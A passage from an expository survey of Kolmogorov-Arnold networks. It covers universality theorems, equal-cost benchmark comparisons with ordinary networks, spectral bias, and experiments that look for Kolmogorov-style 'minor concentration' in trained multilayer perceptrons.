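The theorem also doesn't explain one of the KAN paper's best-known successes, predicting a knot's signature (an even number that mathematicians assign to it) from 17 other quantities. A KAN of shape $[17,1,14]$ with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, while an earlier ordinary network with about 300,000 parameters reached 78%. For 17 inputs, the theorem's shape would have 35 sums in the middle. This KAN has one, so its prediction depends on the inputs only through a single sum of one-variable functions. That a single sum works this well is a striking fact about knots, and it doesn't follow from the theorem, which guarantees that 35 such sums are enough for any continuous function.

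Ismailov's 2026 paper on universality gives exact conditions under which KANs can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set. The conditions apply to networks in which each function is either affine, meaning of the form $at+b$, or equal to one fixed continuous function $\sigma$. If the network may have any number of layers, this approximation is possible if and only if $\sigma$ is not affine. With exactly three layers of functions (two hidden layers in Ismailov's count), it is possible if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

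The three-layer case follows from the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. The first layer forms weighted sums of the inputs, the second applies $\sigma$, and the third adds the results with weights, so this is an ordinary network with one hidden layer.

For polynomials the argument is different. If $\sigma(t)=t^3$, for example, then

$$t^2=\tfrac13\big((t+1)^3-t^3-3t-1\big),$$

so a KAN can compute squares. It gets products from squares by the earlier formula for $2xy$, and further layers multiply the products again. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a generalization of Weierstrass's theorem on polynomials, does the rest. Here depth really is necessary, since any fixed number of layers limits the degree of the polynomials. But the reason lies in the choice of a polynomial $\sigma$, and the splines of Liu and colleagues avoid the problem. Ismailov shows that KANs with those splines are universal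 even if we fix the degree and the grid in advance.

Neither of these arguments uses the 1957 theorem. The Kůrková–Kolmogorov–Arnold networks of 2025 are closer to it, or at least to Kůrková's reading of it. They keep the split into inner and outer functions but approximate both, using small ordinary networks for the inner functions and weighted sums of fixed basis functions for the outer ones.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists several proofs that KANs and ordinary networks can imitate each other under mild conditions. For ordinary networks with activation function $\max(t,0)^k$, Wang and colleagues calculate how large one network must be to reproduce the other. A KAN of the same width, with at most twice as many layers and only two grid intervals, can reproduce any such network. An ordinary network can also reproduce a KAN without the $w$ term, but the number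 of parameters grows from the order of $GW^2L$ to $G^2W^4L$, where $W$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers. They take this as a sign that KANs with fine grids may describe some functions more efficiently than ordinary networks.

That growth comes mostly from counting the weights of fully connected layers. A KAN layer with five inputs, five outputs and piecewise linear functions on 20 intervals has 25 functions with 21 coefficients each, or 525 in total. The corresponding ordinary layer has 575 ReLU units, and fully connecting two such layers takes 330,625 weights. But each function takes a single number as input, so we can first compute the five sums, as the KAN does, and then give every unit one input weight, one bias and one output weight. That takes 1,725 parameters, about three times as many as in the KAN.

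### Comparisons at equal cost

If the two kinds of network can represent the same functions, the practical question is which one learns better with the same resources. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, compared them with equal numbers of parameters and then with equal amounts of arithmetic. The second comparison puts KANs at a greater disadvantage because evaluating splines takes a lot of arithmetic. By the paper's formulas, a connection with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 parameters and takes 262 arithmetic operations, while an ordinary connection has one parameter and takes two operations.

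| Tasks | Data sets | Better at equal parameters | Better at equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine learning data | 8 | ordinary 6, KAN 1, tie 1 | ordinary 6, KAN 1, tie 1 |
| Images | 8 | ordinary 8 | ordinary 8 |
| Audio | 2 | ordinary 2 | ordinary 2 |
| Text | 2 | ordinary 1, KAN slightly on 1 | ordinary 2, one of them narrowly |
| Formulas | 8 | KAN 7 | KAN 2, ordinary 1, about equal 5 |

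KANs clearly outperform ordinary networks only on formulas, and only when the comparison ignores how much arithmetic each network does. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline activation functions, those networks matched or beat the KANs on every formula. This suggests that the KANs' advantage comes from flexible activation functions, which any network can use, and not from Kolmogorov's arrangement of them.

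Liu and colleagues' original KAN paper claimed that KANs forget less when they learn one task after another, and tested this on functions of one variable. Yu and colleagues also tested the claim, using images of handwritten digits and training each network first on 0 to 2, then on 3 to 5, then on 6 to 9. With 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on the first two groups and 95% on the last. The ordinary network scored 74%, 65% and 88% on the three groups.

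Newer benchmarks are more favourable to KANs, though not uniformly. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs had the higher test accuracy on nine of 12 data sets. That comparison covers only accuracy, and the results of Yu and colleagues show how much the winner can depend on the computing resources each network uses. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently better, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster. When the researchers shrank the ordinary network to a comparable size, the versions that kept all 11 hidden layers did best.

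The November 2026 benchmark *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* helps explain why published results conflict. Its task is to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. A KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an ordinary network with default settings did. The difference fell below 0.0001 when the ordinary network had a better activation function and a tuned learning rate, and which network was ahead then depended on whether training was measured in passes or seconds. The paper still recommends KANs as the safer default for this problem. They used parameters more efficiently at sizes from about 400 to 10,000 parameters, and they succeeded more often given the same number of training passes, though not given the same time.

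### KANs learn rough functions more easily

The best defence of KANs is that they can learn the rapidly varying parts of a function in fewer training steps than ordinary networks. Ordinary networks learn the slowly varying parts first and may take very long to learn the fast ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Wang and colleagues, three of whom helped invent KANs, fitted a sum of ten waves with between 5 and 50 cycles on the unit interval. Large enough KANs learned almost all the waves at the same time within 8,000 steps. Ordinary ReLU networks, even deep and wide ones, still had trouble fitting the fastest waves after 80,000 steps.

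Their explanation uses a single KAN layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed bumps. The squared error is therefore a quadratic function of the weights, and gradient descent is slow if this function is much steeper in some directions than in others. For a KAN layer, the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions is at most a constant times the number of inputs, apart from a few directions that barely matter. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the ratio grows like $m^4$, which is 100 million for 100 units. The analysis does not cover deeper KANs, so the evidence for those is experimental.

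Spectral bias can also be useful, because it gives ordinary networks the preference for smooth functions that Poggio and Girosi wanted from a learning method. KANs mostly lack this bias, and Wang and colleagues found that they fit noise more readily. On randomly generated functions, ordinary networks did better when the function was smooth, while KANs reached lower training errors when it was rough. On the hardest cases, however, KANs overfitted until they had ten times as many examples. KANs therefore suit problems with few, noisy examples less well than problems in scientific computing, where researchers often know the equation and can sample as many points as they like.

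### A pattern from the proof

Freedman looks to Kolmogorov's proof because a proof usually reveals more than the theorem itself. In this proof, the inner functions only prepare the inputs so that a simple procedure can find the outer function. The early layers of trained networks might do something similar.

The preparation leaves a visible mark on the derivatives of the hidden values. For two variables there are five hidden sums $z_1,\dots,z_5$, and their derivatives with respect to the two inputs form a matrix with two rows and five columns. In the earlier example with five shifted staircases, the point (0.25, 0.62) has its first coordinate in a gap of system 3 and its second in a gap of system 2. All the other staircases are flat there, so the matrix is

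$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&a&0&0\\0&b&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the slopes in the two gaps. Three of the five columns are zero, one for each reliable system, and which three they are changes from point to point.

We can also choose two of the five columns and take the determinant of the resulting 2 × 2 matrix, which is called a minor. It measures how much the map stretches areas when we look only at those two hidden values. All ten minors are zero except the one for columns 2 and 3, which is $-ab$. Freedman calls this pattern minor concentration, and uses the name whenever a few minors are large and the rest are close to zero.

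The pattern is exact for staircases with flat steps. After infinitely many refinements, it holds only if the inner functions are Lipschitz, as Freedman assumes. In most of the older constructions, the inner functions have zero slope almost everywhere, so all ten minors would be zero at almost every point.

Freedman proposed two experiments. One is to look for minor concentration in trained networks and compare it with what random matrices would show. The other is to push a network towards or away from minor concentration during training and see whether it learns faster or slower. Freedman guesses that concentration appears where a network is forming a concept, and that forcing it too early could do harm.

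### The search in small networks

Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, carried out the first experiment on networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of up to 32 units. The activation function was GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. They used three targets:

- "xor", the product $\sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)\sin(\pi x_3)$, which is learnable but hard
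- a linear function, which is easy
- random numbers, which have no pattern to learn

Freedman and Mulligan trained four networks on each target, with different random starting weights and 1,000 examples per network. Each choice of three of the 32 units gives one 3 × 3 minor, for a total of 4,960. They counted a minor as zero if it fell below a threshold that only about 0.3% of the minors were under before training. They also computed the participation ratio, the sum of the minors' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $r$ minors are equal in size and the others are zero, this ratio is $\sqrt r$, so a low value means high concentration.

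| With 32 hidden units | xor | Linear | Random | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the training data, $R^2$ | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.021 | – |
| 3 × 3 minors counted as zero | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 0.3% |
| Participation ratio, single derivatives | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Participation ratio, 3 × 3 minors | 16.2 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 27.3 |

Here $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a network that does no better than a constant. Training on xor clearly changes the 3 × 3 minors but barely changes the single derivatives. Squaring the participation ratio gives a rough effective number of large minors, which falls from about 740 to about 260. In Kolmogorov's construction this number would be 1, so the networks move in the predicted direction but remain far from that value.

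Several controls support the result. Freedman and Mulligan rotated the hidden values at random, which preserves the map's geometry but mixes the units. The largest minors shrank, so they depend on particular groups of units. Rotating the inputs of the xor function left most measures unchanged. The near-zero derivatives belonged to different units at different inputs, as in the proof, whereas dead units would be flat everywhere. When Freedman and Mulligan varied the frequency of the sine waves, the pattern was strongest for targets of medium difficulty and faded for very easy targets and ones too hard for the network to learn.

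But some of this concentration has a simpler explanation and would occur even if Kolmogorov's proof had nothing to do with it. A ReLU unit is exactly flat wherever its total input is negative, and a GELU unit is nearly flat where its total input is strongly negative. Any network of such units has some that are flat at some inputs and not at others, and a network has to use this switching more to learn a complicated function than to learn a linear one.

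The results also differ from the proof because the trained pattern depends on the target function. It appears for xor but not for a linear function, whereas Kolmogorov's inner functions are the same for every target. This is partly because these networks have no outer functions to learn. Their output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so all the nonlinearity must come from the hidden layer.

### Larger networks and a better measure

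Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025), in *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, looked for the pattern in networks that recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 units. There were too many minors to compute them all, so they sampled up to 10,000 combinations each of units and of pixels. The minors were again more concentrated after training than before, and the effect was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. This held for pixels close together and for pixels at least 14 apart, half the width of the image.

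These networks have too few hidden sums to have the structure of the proof. For 784 inputs, Kolmogorov's formula needs 1,569 hidden sums, and the proof's count of reliable systems fails with fewer. The experiment therefore found concentration in these networks only in a general sense.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that concentration improves performance. Networks of all three sizes reached about 98% accuracy, although the larger ones had the stronger pattern. A second set of networks, trained on images shifted by up to four pixels, had about 30% lower concentration and 96% accuracy. Vanherreweghe and colleagues suggest that more varied examples reduce the need for an extreme geometry.

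Comparisons between network sizes are tricky, however, because the participation ratio can take larger values in larger networks. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, replaced it with a measure that runs from 0, when all $N$ minors are equally large, to 1, when only one is nonzero. For a participation ratio $P$, one version is

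$$1-\frac{2\ln P}{\ln N}.$$

They repeated the xor experiment with 4,096 examples. For the 3 × 3 minors, this measure rose from 0.26 to 0.47 with eight units and from 0.12 to 0.64 with 32, so the larger network still changed more.

### Does the pattern help learning?

The timing in this replication fits the idea that the hidden layer first prepares the data. With 32 units, concentration had risen from 0.12 to 0.2 after 19 passes through the examples, when the network's predictions were still no better than predicting a constant. $R^2$ passed 0.25 only after 38 passes. But concentration peaked at 0.66 after 238 passes and then declined slightly, while $R^2$ kept rising to 0.93. Freedman and Mulligan also saw concentration peak before the network performed best, and could not explain it.

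The two xor experiments also count against a simple link between concentration and fit. With 32 units, Fernández and colleagues ended with a participation ratio of about 4.9, which indicates far more concentration than Freedman and Mulligan's 16.2, but their networks fitted the function less well (0.93 against 0.985).

One difference is that many of their units had died. At the peak, about 13 of the 32 had input weights of practically zero. If the minors formed from the other 19 units were all equally large, they would make up 969 of the 4,960, and the dead units alone would bring the measure to 0.19. So dead units, which Freedman and Mulligan do not count as part of the pattern, explain some of the concentration here, but not most of it.

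The strongest evidence that the pattern is useful comes from the random targets. When Freedman and Mulligan computed each training step from all 1,000 examples instead of 250, the networks developed nearly the same pattern as for xor, although they still could not memorize the random numbers. Freedman and Mulligan then froze the hidden layer and trained a new network with one hidden layer on its outputs. This combination memorized a notable share of the numbers, but only if the frozen layer had been trained on all examples at once, which is when the pattern had appeared. The combination did worse with an untrained frozen layer, as did a network with a single hidden layer of 264 units.

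We would expect this if the pattern prepares data for a later layer. But training on all the examples at once also changes the hidden layer in other ways, any of which could be the cause. These networks also had to memorize random numbers, so none of them could generalize to new ones.

Only an intervention can show whether the pattern helps a network learn or merely accompanies learning. Freedman and Mulligan write that penalizing the pattern during training can prevent learning, but they give no data, and they expect that encouraging it to speed up learning will take considerable care. Even with data, the effect of a penalty would be hard to interpret. If the penalty discourages units from being flat at some inputs and steep at others, it pushes the network towards a linear function, which cannot fit xor whether or not Kolmogorov's pattern matters. A fair test would need a second penalty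 that restricts the network's nonlinearity equally but does not affect the concentration of minors.

Vanherreweghe and colleagues describe their study as observational and suggest another experiment that avoids penalties. Researchers could first train a network on random labels, so that it develops the pattern without learning anything about the real task, and then measure whether it learns the real labels faster than a fresh network.
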